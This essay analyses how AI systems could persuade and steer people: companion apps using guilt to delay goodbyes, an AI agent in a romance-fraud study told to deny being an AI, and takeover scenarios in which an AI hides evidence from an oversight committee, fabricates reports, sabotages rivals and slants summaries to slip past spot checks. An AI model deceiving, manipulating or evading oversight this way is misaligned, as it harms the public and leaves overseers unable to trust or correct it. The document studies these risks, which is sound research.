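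AI companions can also benefit people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports experiments in which companions made people less lonely. Kirk and colleagues found that warm companions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but a month of use brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health. Relief that fades by the next day gives people a reason to return, which might explain why studies find both short-term comfort and heavier use among lonely people.

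### Tests that gave the AI a goal

Companion apps aim to keep users talking, a goal the users may not share. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, said goodbye 200 times to chatbots on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to delay the user, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so the behaviour is a product choice.

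De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After a polite reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Curiosity helped explain both the extra time and the extra messages. Anger helped explain the messages but not the time, and enjoyment explained neither. In a sample of people who kept talking, three-quarters told the chatbot again that they wanted to leave.

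This steers people, but apparently not through a relationship. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Ten extra minutes is little time to form a relationship, and De Freitas and colleagues think that appeals to guilt might gain strength in longer ones. Still, their result shows that an app can delay people who have no bond with it.

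Short conversations can also change what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted sponsored books to people choosing a book. Even when the books carried a "Sponsored" label and participants knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% picked a sponsored book. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, the figure fell to 40.7%. The buyers valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without a sales pitch. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot also had sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions.

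Such studies set the baseline that a companion would have to beat, and trust may not be enough to do so. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than human advisers, but the chatbot did not change what they gave to charity.

The best test of an AI pursuing a goal through a relationship is in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the study of romance-baiting fraud. Each of its 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners every day for a week, believing that both were people. One was an AI agent told to deny being an AI. It sent short, slightly misspelt messages, waited a few minutes before replying and got back in touch after long silences. The other was a university employee with six hours of training. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

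About ten participants (46%) agreed to install the app the AI recommended, and about four (18%) agreed to install the one the human recommended. Participants trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages, and one called it "almost addictive". This fits the idea that a relationship makes people more compliant, but the study had no group that received the request from a stranger. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, so the AI's request may just have been more attractive. Agreeing to install an app during a paid university study also carries little risk, so the result may not apply to riskier choices.

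The effect of AI companions on voting is harder to study, because a trial would need to compare a companion that had built a relationship over weeks and then argued for a candidate with an unfamiliar chatbot that made the same case. The trials described here include either the relationship or the political goal, but not both, so they don't show whether people would be persuaded by a companion's political views or become suspicious of its sudden interest in an election.

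### Reports of serious harm

Lawsuits have followed the deaths of young people who used chatbots, as Kirk and colleagues note, and De Freitas and colleagues mention legal disputes over Character.ai and Chai. Research has established that some users become deeply attached to chatbots. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users described reactions that resembled grief. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions (2026)* found emotional attachment in 4,432 posts by Character.AI users, about a fifth of the posts it examined, although people who post about a chatbot are probably more attached than those who don't.

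It is still disputed whether a chatbot caused a particular death and whether its maker is responsible. The lawsuits reflect a concern that companies put engagement ahead of safety, but a legal complaint is one side's account. To judge it, a court has to consider the full conversations, what else was happening in the person's life, and whether they would have come to harm anyway.

Counting the cases that reach the news cannot show how common such harm is, even if each case is well documented. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a severe mental health crisis in a given month. Among the 1.2 billion people who use OpenAI's products each week, that would be 120,000 people a month even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Many of them would talk about it with the chatbot, and some of those conversations would look terrible afterwards. Real harm can also go unnoticed, because families may never see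 the messages.

Trials are too small to rule out rare serious harm. If none of 2,028 participants comes to serious harm, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at about 3 ÷ 2,028, or one person in 676. Even a much lower rate would affect many people in a product with a billion users. Trials also recruit from the general population and monitor participants' welfare, so they may miss the users at greatest risk.

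Proof that a chatbot harmed someone would not necessarily show that it steered them. A chatbot that agrees with someone's delusions can be dangerous because it follows the user too readily, with no goal of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have this in mind in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay. They write that the spread of AI companions, and harms such as "AI psychosis" that come from chatbots agreeing too much, "have taken most observers by surprise", while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had predicted, has not materialised.

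The remark supports their view that nobody can work out a technology's social effects from its capabilities alone, and it applies to their own prediction too. If few people expected millions of users to befriend chatbots, earlier judgements about how persuasive AI could become probably gave little weight to friendship.

### Acting against one's interest for someone else

Relationships are the hardest case for the self-interest condition, because people regularly make sacrifices for those they love, such as lending money they cannot spare, giving up jobs or lying to protect a partner. A stranger has to convince the target that an act is good for the target, but a friend can simply say they need it, because the target already cares what happens to them. If people's interests include the welfare of those they love, such sacrifices may not count as acting against their interests, in which case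 the ceiling prediction does not cover them.

Romance-baiting fraud shows how much influence trained people can already gain by building relationships. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* draws on interviews with 145 people who worked in the business. Bosses divide the work into stages. Junior workers contact large numbers of people, drop those who seem poor or sceptical, and spend weeks or months winning the trust of the rest. Senior staff then persuade the victim to invest. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

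The junior workers follow scripts and are not exceptional persuaders. One former worker recalled that "we just had to copy and paste". In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did this kind of work. Time and attention apparently make up for much of the skill they lack. Trained humans can already ruin people through long relationships, so an AI that only matched them, as the ceiling prediction allows, would still be dangerous.

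These scam operations increasingly use AI. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish. Coerced workers still cost less than the models, and bosses left the final stage, when victims are persuaded to hand over their savings, to their most skilled people. So far, AI has helped to build trust before that stage.

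Victims of this fraud believe they are talking to a human being, whereas people with AI companions usually know they are not. It is unclear how much anyone would sacrifice for something they know is a machine. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the reply "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" kept people in the chat only 26 seconds longer than a polite goodbye did, and guilt did not explain the difference. Some participants were irritated, and one told the chatbot that it was about to stop existing.

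But those people had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. After a month with a warm AI, more of Kirk and colleagues' participants thought that AI might have feelings, and 44% of the whole group said goodbye when they could have just left. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people who had talked with the AI only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. This suggests that people's sense of obligation to an AI can grow with time, but saying goodbye is too small a sacrifice to suggest that they would ever give up money or safety for one.

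### Friends and partners already do this

Defenders of the ceiling argument can reasonably reply that friends, partners and relatives have always influenced people in these ways. Unlike a chatbot, they can also lend money, help with a house move or sit with someone in hospital, and they have something to lose if their advice is bad. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted friend might be more persuasive than even the AI that beat the debaters. On this view, an AI companion can at best match the influence of a good friend, which society has coped with.

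This is probably right about the influence of one companion on one person. But a human friend has limited time. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours a day could spend 15 minutes with each of 32 people, so it would take more than 31,000 such friends to reach a million. One AI system can talk to a million people and remember what each of them told it.

Public figures have a kind of relationship with millions of people. The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial interaction" for the one-sided bonds that audiences form with radio and television performers. Hwang and colleagues point out that an AI, unlike a performer, can talk back. It can answer each person's private questions at any hour, which no broadcaster can do for a whole audience.

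The number of people with AI companions also matters because one company can decide what many companions recommend. Human friends disagree, so much of their influence cancels out. In the steering-vector trial's survey, 4% of British adults, or roughly 2.2 million people, used AI daily for company or support. If a human friend moved each of them 5 points in an independently random direction on some question, the average shift would be about 5 ÷ √2,200,000, or 0.003 points. If their AI companions all moved them just 1 point in the same direction, the average shift would be 1 point, about 300 times as much.

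People in the same town or party tend to agree, so the influence of real friends is not random and would produce a larger shift than this. Several companies also compete for these users, and their chatbots may not all push the same way. The comparison shows only that a companion can influence each person less than a friend does and still have a larger effect on a population, if one owner or one AI system sets the direction.

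Human friends are also a defence because they notice when someone's new adviser is giving bad advice, and companions might weaken that defence by replacing them. In the relationship-advice study, participants ended the week more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Over the five days, they had become less comfortable asking people, except in the group whose model used a survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a profile seems more like a machine, and therefore less like a substitute for a person. If they are right, the companions that most resemble human friends are also the most likely to replace them as sources of advice.

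## Choosing whom to influence: decision-makers and unusually susceptible people

A persuader with a large audience can target people whose decisions affect many others, or people who are unusually easy to influence. Lobbyists seek out ministers, judges and executives for the first reason. Fraudsters who email a million strangers are looking for susceptible people, and they don't care who answers as long as a few do.

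### Why a small average can hide a large total

In the formula for aggregate influence, each person's lasting change, c, counts in proportion to the weight of their decision, w. Most experiments report only the average of c. Rewriting the total in terms of averages gives

A = n × (average w × average c + cov(w, c))

The covariance, cov(w, c), is positive if people with weightier decisions (higher w) change more (higher c) than others, and negative if they change less. Targeting people with weightier decisions increases this covariance. An experiment on paid volunteers estimates the average of c but provides no evidence about the covariance.

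Suppose a country of 100,000 people has 100 officials, each of whose decisions has 10,000 times the weight of an ordinary citizen's. Shifting everyone's views by one point has a total weighted effect of about 1.1 million points. Shifting only the officials' views, by five points each, has an effect of 5 million, although the average shift across the country is 0.005 points, too small for any survey to detect. The weights are invented, but whenever a few people's decisions matter far more than the rest, influencing those people can have a large effect while barely changing the average.

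Now suppose that all decisions matter equally, but a chatbot could move one especially suggestible person in 1,000 by 50 points and nobody else. The average shift would be 0.05 points, and a trial with 2,000 participants would include about two such people. Ten million users would include about 10,000. They would have little effect on most elections, but they would be more than enough for a task that needs a few hundred committed helpers.

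Finding unusually susceptible people is cheap for a company whose users start the conversations. Chen and colleagues paid five cents per conversation for computing, so talking to 1,000 people to find one would cost $50. A persuader who also had to buy people's attention, at $2.39 or more per conversation, would pay at least about $2,400.

The search for susceptible people can be crude. If 1,000 people in a million are susceptible, and one conversation correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, the first round produces a list of about 51,000 names, of whom only 900 are susceptible. A second conversation with everyone on the list cuts it to about 3,300, and a third to about 850, of whom roughly 730 are susceptible. This optimistically assumes that the mistakes in each round are independent. Romance-baiting gangs do something similar when junior workers drop anyone who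 seems poor or sceptical.

A persuader who can try everyone doesn't need to identify susceptible people in advance. Doing so would be a kind of forecasting, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think has a high irreducible error, so they could object to a strategy that relied on it.

It is much less clear how many people are very susceptible. The post *slightly super persuasion will do* cites "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions during long conversations with chatbots, as proof that existing AI can lead some people to wreck their lives. These cases show that some people are vulnerable, but not that anyone could steer them towards a chosen act.

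A person's susceptibility may also vary by topic. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes research in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments depended on a person's earlier opinion, their knowledge of the topic and how much they cared about it. Someone who is easy to persuade about trade policy may be hard to persuade about vaccines, so an operator might have to look for susceptible people again for each new purpose.

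### Matching the message to the person

Tailoring, which campaigners often call microtargeting, changes what a persuader says to people, not which people the persuader chooses. Researchers have studied tailoring far more than they have studied targeting people for their influence over decisions or their susceptibility, and the findings on tailoring are mixed.

The most quoted result in favour of personalisation comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025). *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as evidence that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, which would turn a 30% chance into about 44%. But Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with personal information to humans without it, so the AI's other advantages may account for much of the gap.

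Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of tailoring in their UK study of 19 models. They tried three methods:

- They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and the participant's own explanation of it.
- They trained models on conversations labelled with that information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They used all of this information to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies.

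Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points across methods, an improvement of about 5% on a typical effect of 9.4 points. No tailoring method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Telling a model to concentrate on facts added 2.3 points.

In another experiment, summarised in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), GPT-3 clearly changed people's attitudes, but tailored messages did only modestly better than a well-written generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Messages tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic messages in both studies, while correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one.

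If a correct match adds g to the effect and a mismatch subtracts l, tailoring helps only when the persuader guesses right more often than l / (g + l). If a mismatch subtracts three times as much as a match adds, the persuader has to guess right more than 75% of the time.

Tailoring messages might work better with richer information about the recipients. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), some researchers think demographic facts are too limited and that personality or moral values would work better. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles outperformed unmatched ones, including on how much people were willing to pay. The gain from tailoring may grow as companies learn more about their users. For now, personal data is probably more useful for deciding whom to approach than what to tell them.

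### Advisers to the powerful in the forecasters' scenarios

The forecasters mostly focus on AI influencing people whose decisions matter most. In *AI 2027*, AI gains influence over powerful people by giving them useful advice. Executives at the fictional company OpenBrain are at first wary of deferring to the AI system Agent-3 on budgets and government relations, but become less so as its advice on short-term decisions keeps working out. The President, who is used to people flattering him and later betraying him, wonders whether the AIs are doing the same. OpenBrain reassures him that its tests show they are obedient.

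In the scenario's darker ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which some researchers distrust. Its successor, Agent-5, works out what evidence would make the committee stop the project and makes sure none appears, while supplying evidence that encourages trust. By December 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and nearly all do so for hours every day. It influences them by adjusting its advice, playing down arguments for actions that would harm its interests, and brokering favours, for example by telling one official what a senator might want in exchange for support.

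In a note on "superpersuasion", *AI 2027* describes Agent-5's methods as ordinary office politics and lobbying. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at these as a typical corporate lobbyist, and it doesn't claim that Agent-5 could talk anyone into anything. If so, a ceiling on persuasion would not affect the story.

That goes slightly too far, because according to the same note, officials trust Agent-5 for an advantage no lobbyist has: its advice is better and faster than anyone else's. The story therefore doesn't need superhuman persuasion, but it does seem to need superhuman judgement on the questions officials care about. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. If they are right, ministers would have less reason to defer to an AI on strategy. Ministers might still defer to it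 because it is quick and always available, and many leaders already rely on advisers who are no better than average.

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story by Alex Kastner published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, prompted Kokotajlo's comparison with a million robots. In the story, an AI called Agent-5 advises the chief executive on his appearance, writes his speeches and tells him what to post online. It helps every other ambitious person in the same way, but slightly less well, and occasionally sabotages the chief executive's rivals at decisive moments. When members of the oversight committee consider seizing more power, Agent-5's predecessor talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. A politician close to the chief executive becomes president and appoints him special adviser, then gradually loses control to him as he replaces the other advisers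 with loyal ones.

Everyone in the story gets good advice, so the influence comes from giving one person better advice than the others. Suppose a career depends on winning a series of contests, and better advice raises the favoured person's chance in each from 50% to 60%. This multiplies their chance of winning all n contests by 1.2ⁿ, which is about 2.5 for five contests and more than ten for thirteen. No single piece of advice would look suspicious. Winning all thirteen would still be unlikely, since the chance rises only from about one in 8,000 to about one in 770.

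A small, steady advantage helps most when someone is already near the top and has few contests left to win. In the discussion of the scenario, Kastner similarly says that the chief executive starts with power and prestige and "is not some random guy". Like Kokotajlo, he thinks it could be enough for Agent-5 to match the best humans at politics, if it also knew what every important person wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them.

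### Backing many human allies

*Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI might back a portfolio of human allies as its proxies. It argues that because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each took over a state with human abilities, an AI with similar abilities could presumably help someone do it again. One objection is that these men were lucky. The post's answer is that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, and that an AI could also wait.

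History shows that takeovers are possible, but not that anyone can bring them about reliably, because most people with the same ambitions failed. A portfolio of proxies is meant to solve this problem. If each proxy has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 proxies give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. But if each also has an independent 2% chance of exposing the scheme, there is an 87% chance that at least one will.

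A large portfolio of proxies is therefore dangerous only if the proxies have little to expose. That would be true if they thought they were just using a good assistant, as the politicians in Kastner's story do. Nobody could then reveal the scheme by confessing, and the only evidence would be a pattern across many users' conversations. The company that runs the AI could look for this pattern, but a single user could not.

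The heads of AI companies, likely the first targets according to the post, could give an AI access to hundreds of millions of users and to the software that other companies write with that AI. The post also argues that they are unusually easy to persuade about AI, because they tend to expect it to turn out well and, like everyone, favour what they helped to create. If so, the people with more influence also tend to be easier to persuade, which is the worst case.

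A commenter on the same post had seen the opposite pattern, in which most people who fell in love with chatbots were older and about four-fifths were women. The young engineers and security experts who would be most useful to an AI as allies seemed surprisingly resistant. This is one person's impression of romantic attachment, and an executive unmoved by a chatbot's affection could still trust its analysis.

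### Who already takes advice from AI

The scenarios depend on powerful people consulting AI, and many already do. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. In it, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts AI level with experts and web searches. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) describes a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, only 18% of whom thought their governments used AI effectively.

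The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It argues that these figures undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Doctors and lawyers often began using AI without waiting for their institutions to decide.

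"Using AI" can mean anything from shortening an email to choosing a treatment, so Penta Group's question about people's perspective is the most relevant of these. But even a policymaker whose perspective is informed by AI may reject most of what it suggests.

Individual cases are also hard to interpret. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind them, which matched the answer several chatbots gave when asked how to fix trade deficits (Marsh, 2026, *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*). The administration denied that AI was the source, and officials could have arrived at such a simple formula themselves. In November 2026, the British government confirmed that an aide had asked ChatGPT about a draft of a speech by the prime minister, Andy Burnham, but said that nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, 2026,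 *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*). Outsiders can rarely check such denials, so nobody knows how much AI advice already shapes what governments do.

### Whether advice changes decisions

Much of the experimental evidence concerns private individuals and their own lives. Akbulut and colleagues summarise several such experiments, including one by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. They might have done the same without the advice.

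Landes and colleagues varied the reasons an AI gave for its moral advice and found that few people followed advice with bad reasons. This gives people some protection against an AI that argues badly, but less against one that can find a respectable argument for almost any course of action, which current models are rather good at.

Flattery is a more likely problem for leaders, who already receive plenty of it. Cheng and colleagues found that language models flatter people who ask for advice more than human advisers do. In a follow-up, flattering advice about a conflict confirmed what people already felt and so made them less inclined to act considerately towards the other person.

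An AI adviser that praises every plan makes leaders more confident in whatever they were going to do, without steering them toward any particular plan. If it praises only the plans that suit it and raises reasonable-sounding doubts about the rest, it can steer a leader without ever proposing anything, and the leader would experience this as frank advice. In principle, this selective praise is easy to test for by giving an AI matched pairs of plans that differ only in whom they benefit and comparing how strongly it supports each one.

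### Staff, rivals and institutions

Decision-makers are better defended than ordinary chatbot users. They have staff who read the documents, rivals who look for their mistakes, and rules about where advice may come from. For example, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish government departments let civil servants use some AI tools but forbid them to generate answers with AI. (TDs are members of the lower house of the Irish parliament.) One commenter on Kastner's scenario compared Agent-5 to TikTok and doubted that the app could ever have put a strongly pro-Beijing candidate in power, because the losing side would have noticed something was wrong.

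Cody Rushing's *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) tries to answer this kind of objection. It describes a hypothetical politician whose AI wants to turn them against a loyal adviser. In its usual helpful tone, the AI tells the politician that the chief of staff has noticed the adviser leaving much of his work to his own AI, that a think-tank report shows his foreign policy advice has been poor, and that constituents have sent angry emails demanding action on an issue he said to ignore. The AI has fabricated the report and some of the emails. The politician also recently ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, which led to $40 million in repair costs. When the politician asks for the case in the adviser's favour, the AI supplies the weakest version it can find.

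The politician in this story does check the claim, but every source leads back to the same AI. Suppose each of five advisers has a 50% chance of spotting a falsehood. If they work independently, the falsehood gets past all of them only about 3% of the time. If all five rely on the same AI summary, they will tend to miss the same things, and if they miss exactly the same things, the falsehood gets through half the time. Adding staff helps only if some of them get their information elsewhere.

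The story is bleak partly because Rushing chose a pessimistic case, in which the AIs outperform humans at every remote job, work hard to deceive, and cooperate with one another. But one weakness in the story does not depend on those assumptions. A government department can lose its independent sources of information simply because everyone in it finds the same assistant convenient.

A commenter on Rushing's post makes the more damaging objection that human technical advisers are often biased too. They exaggerate the threats in their own field, have political leanings and hold a good deal of influence, but nobody would call them extremely persuasive. The commenter expects AI advisers to have a similar role unless they are superhuman at persuasion or at making decisions.

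This is a sensible baseline, and it probably describes most official use of AI today. The comparison is weaker when one system advises a whole government. A general who exaggerates military threats competes with an economist who exaggerates the cost of responding to them, and a politician learns to discount both. A single AI advising all three could be biased in the same direction with each of them.

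### From nudging groups to making one person act

One commenter objected to Kastner's story that no known mechanism leads from nudging large groups to making one person do a specific thing. The commenter could suggest only blackmail, with an AI inferring people's secrets from what they write.

For some purposes, the AI could succeed by persuading any one of many people. If any of 200 officials could leak a document, and each had an independent 2% chance of agreeing, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would agree. But most would refuse, and some of those would report the request. This approach fails when only one person, such as a president, can make the decision.

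An adviser can choose when to persuade as well as whom. In *AI 2027*, two changed votes would have reversed the committee's 6–4 decision. A little persuasion rarely changes a firm decision, but it can settle one on which someone is evenly divided. An adviser who is present for hundreds of decisions can choose to influence only the close ones. Experiments that measure the average effect of advice would miss this, because most of the decisions would be unaffected.

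The most convincing answer is that an adviser can influence decisions through what it reports. A safety engineer who reads a false report that a bridge has passed inspection will approve the bridge without anyone having to persuade them. Similarly, a commenter on Kastner's scenario suggested that a system running experiments inside an AI company could bias the results so that managers reach the conclusion it prefers. False or biased reports supply the missing mechanism because they lead a particular person to take a distinct action. The ceiling argument and its self-interest condition do not apply, because the engineer is doing their job properly with false information.

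This route works only if the person depends on the adviser for the facts and nobody checks them. Both conditions can hold in practice. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses generative AI tools in every asylum decision, including one that summarises the applicant's case. Experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July and found more errors than in the pilot. Open Rights Group does not allege that anyone slanted the summaries, but if a system did, checks on this scale would probably miss it.

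Suppose a system slants 1% of 10,000 summaries. A random check of 30 has about a 26% chance of including at least one slanted summary. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95% and is still practical. But if the system slants only the summaries of the five most important cases, a random check of 300 has about a 14% chance of including any of them, so inspectors would need to choose cases by importance too.

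## Control over the information people see

Information control influences people by selecting what they see, without needing an argument. An AI system that can mislead an official by slanting a report could mislead the public in the same way, through the news and answers it supplies. Kokotajlo's "feeders" are tools for this kind of control.

Information control can mislead even people who reason carefully, because someone else has chosen the information they reason from. People can discount a salesperson's pitch because they know the salesperson wants something, but when they read a page of search results, they usually see no pitch to discount.

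### Misleading people with true statements

An assistant can mislead people without saying anything false, by leaving out one side of the evidence. Suppose researchers have run 20 studies of whether a policy works, and 10 came out in favour and 10 against. A study has a two-in-three chance of a favourable result if the policy works and a one-in-three chance if it doesn't, so each favourable result doubles the odds that the policy works and each unfavourable result halves them. Someone who starts out undecided and reads all 20 studies should end up undecided. If the assistant mentions only five of the favourable ones, the odds double five times, from 1:1 to 32:1, and the reader becomes 97% sure that the policy works.

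The assistant's answer contains no factual errors, and the reader's arithmetic is correct. The reader's only mistake is to treat the five studies as a fair sample. If they knew that there were 20 studies and that the assistant never mentions unfavourable ones, they would learn from the answer only that at least five studies favoured the policy. There is an 85% chance of that even if the policy is useless, so they should end up about 54% sure that it works.

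Balanced coverage elsewhere would not correct the error, because two favourable studies and two unfavourable ones cancel out and leave the odds at 32:1. To correct it, the reader would have to come across about five of the unfavourable studies that the assistant left out.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar effect on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and then an AI gave them another example. For one group, the AI had instructions to pick examples that fitted both the rule and the person's guess, so someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12. The examples were genuine, but only 8.4% of this group found the rule, compared with 29.5% of people who saw even numbers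 from a random list. The success rate was similarly low, at 5.9%, for people who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about examples. More people dropped out of the random group, but counting all of its dropouts as failures would still give it a success rate of about 25%.

Batista and Griffiths also proved that this happens to a perfectly rational reasoner who wrongly assumes the examples are a fair sample. Each person grows more certain of whatever they guessed first, while the mix of beliefs across the population stays the same on average. An assistant that picked its facts to suit its owner would be more dangerous politically, because it would push everyone in the same direction.

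If an assistant presents only one side of an issue, a user can often get around this by asking for the other side's case. Omission works better on subjects that people don't know to ask about, such as a scandal that never appears in their news. It is also hard to prove. A 200-word summary of a 10,000-word report has to leave out about 98% of it, so a missing fact isn't a sign of bias unless the same kind of fact is repeatedly left out.

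### Where a system can filter

| Point of control | What the system decides | How a user could notice a slant |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a feed | Which posts come first and which never appear | Compare feeds with other people |
| Choosing search results | Which pages are near the top | Read pages much further down |
| Answering a question | Which facts go into a single reply | Open the sources or ask elsewhere |
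| Summarising news | What to keep from a longer text | Read the original |
| Suggesting text | Which ideas a writer sees while composing | Write without the suggestions |
| Leaving out a subject | Whether it comes up at all | Already know about it |

Feeds are a leading source of news. In a Reuters Institute survey of 48 markets, reported in The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), 54% of people got news through social media and video networks, compared with 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. In selected major markets, 12% of people use TikTok for news, up from 1% in 2020, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*.

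Far fewer people get news from chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. These figures cover standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and exclude the AI summaries that Google now places above many search results but turns off for some breaking news.

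About a third of people who use chatbots for news have them summarise it, and a third ask them whether a news source is reliable. A biased chatbot could therefore discredit the sources that might expose its bias.

In the markets surveyed, 9% of people use chatbots for news, and 4% say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. So close to half of chatbot news users say they regularly check the source. If they report their habits accurately, this is a better safeguard than the 4% figure suggests.

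### Search rankings

The psychologist Robert Epstein ran the best-known experiments on search. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), he and Ronald Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. They also found that a search engine could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

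*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) tested the method on subjects other than elections. Its 1,137 American participants each researched artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay, and had no strong views on their topic beforehand. They read a short case for each side, gave their opinion, and then spent up to 15 minutes on an imitation of Google. Everyone researching a topic got the same real web pages, but in different orders. A third saw one side's pages at the top, a third saw the other side's, and the rest saw the two sides alternate. Biased rankings raised the number of people who chose the favoured view by 25.0% for AI, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay.

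Those percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. In the AI experiment, 246 people saw biased rankings, and the number who chose the favoured view rose from 124 to 155, a net gain of 31 people, or about 13 in every 100. That is still a large change for a quarter of an hour of reading, given that nobody hid any pages.

Epstein and Robertson also proposed a way to work out how close an election would have to be for rankings to decide it. Suppose a share i of voters use the internet, a share u of those are undecided, and the undecided ones lean equally towards two candidates. If biased rankings increase one candidate's supporters among them by a fraction m, then m × i × u / 2 of all voters change sides, and each of them changes the gap by two votes. The gap between the candidates moves by

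i × u × m

With 80% of voters online, 10% of them undecided and an m of 25%, the gap moves by 2 percentage points.

This is probably close to the largest effect rankings could have. Participants searched once, on a subject they had hardly considered, with no campaign under way, and answered immediately afterwards. If 40% of the effect lasted until polling day, the same share that remained a month after some chatbot conversations, the gap would move by 0.8 points.

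Search engines increasingly put a direct answer above the list of results. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports an experiment with 421 people in which adding a biased answer box to biased rankings increased the shift in opinions from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But people with the box opened an average of 3.4 pages instead of 4.3. The box mattered mainly because people read less of the other material. A chatbot's reply can reduce their reading further, since it may be the only thing they read.

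### Social media feeds

Experiments on feeds have produced smaller effects, and some found none. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. People saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarisation. Other studies of Meta's platforms found no effect on attitudes from like-minded posts or extra political news.

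Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching an algorithm off is a poor test of what it did while it was on. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to take part in an experiment, randomly assigning them to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which is the default. The table shows the results for the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed.

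| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of their policy priorities that matched Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

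Switching the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had no detectable effect on people's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm favoured conservative posts over those of traditional media and led people to follow conservative activists. Users kept following these activists after the algorithm was turned off, which would explain why turning it off had no detectable effect. If this explanation is right, the null results from 2020 show only that a chronological feed doesn't undo the effects of years with an algorithmic one.

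This is a good explanation, but the experiment could not randomise which feed people had used beforehand. The quarter of users who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways that make them easier to influence.

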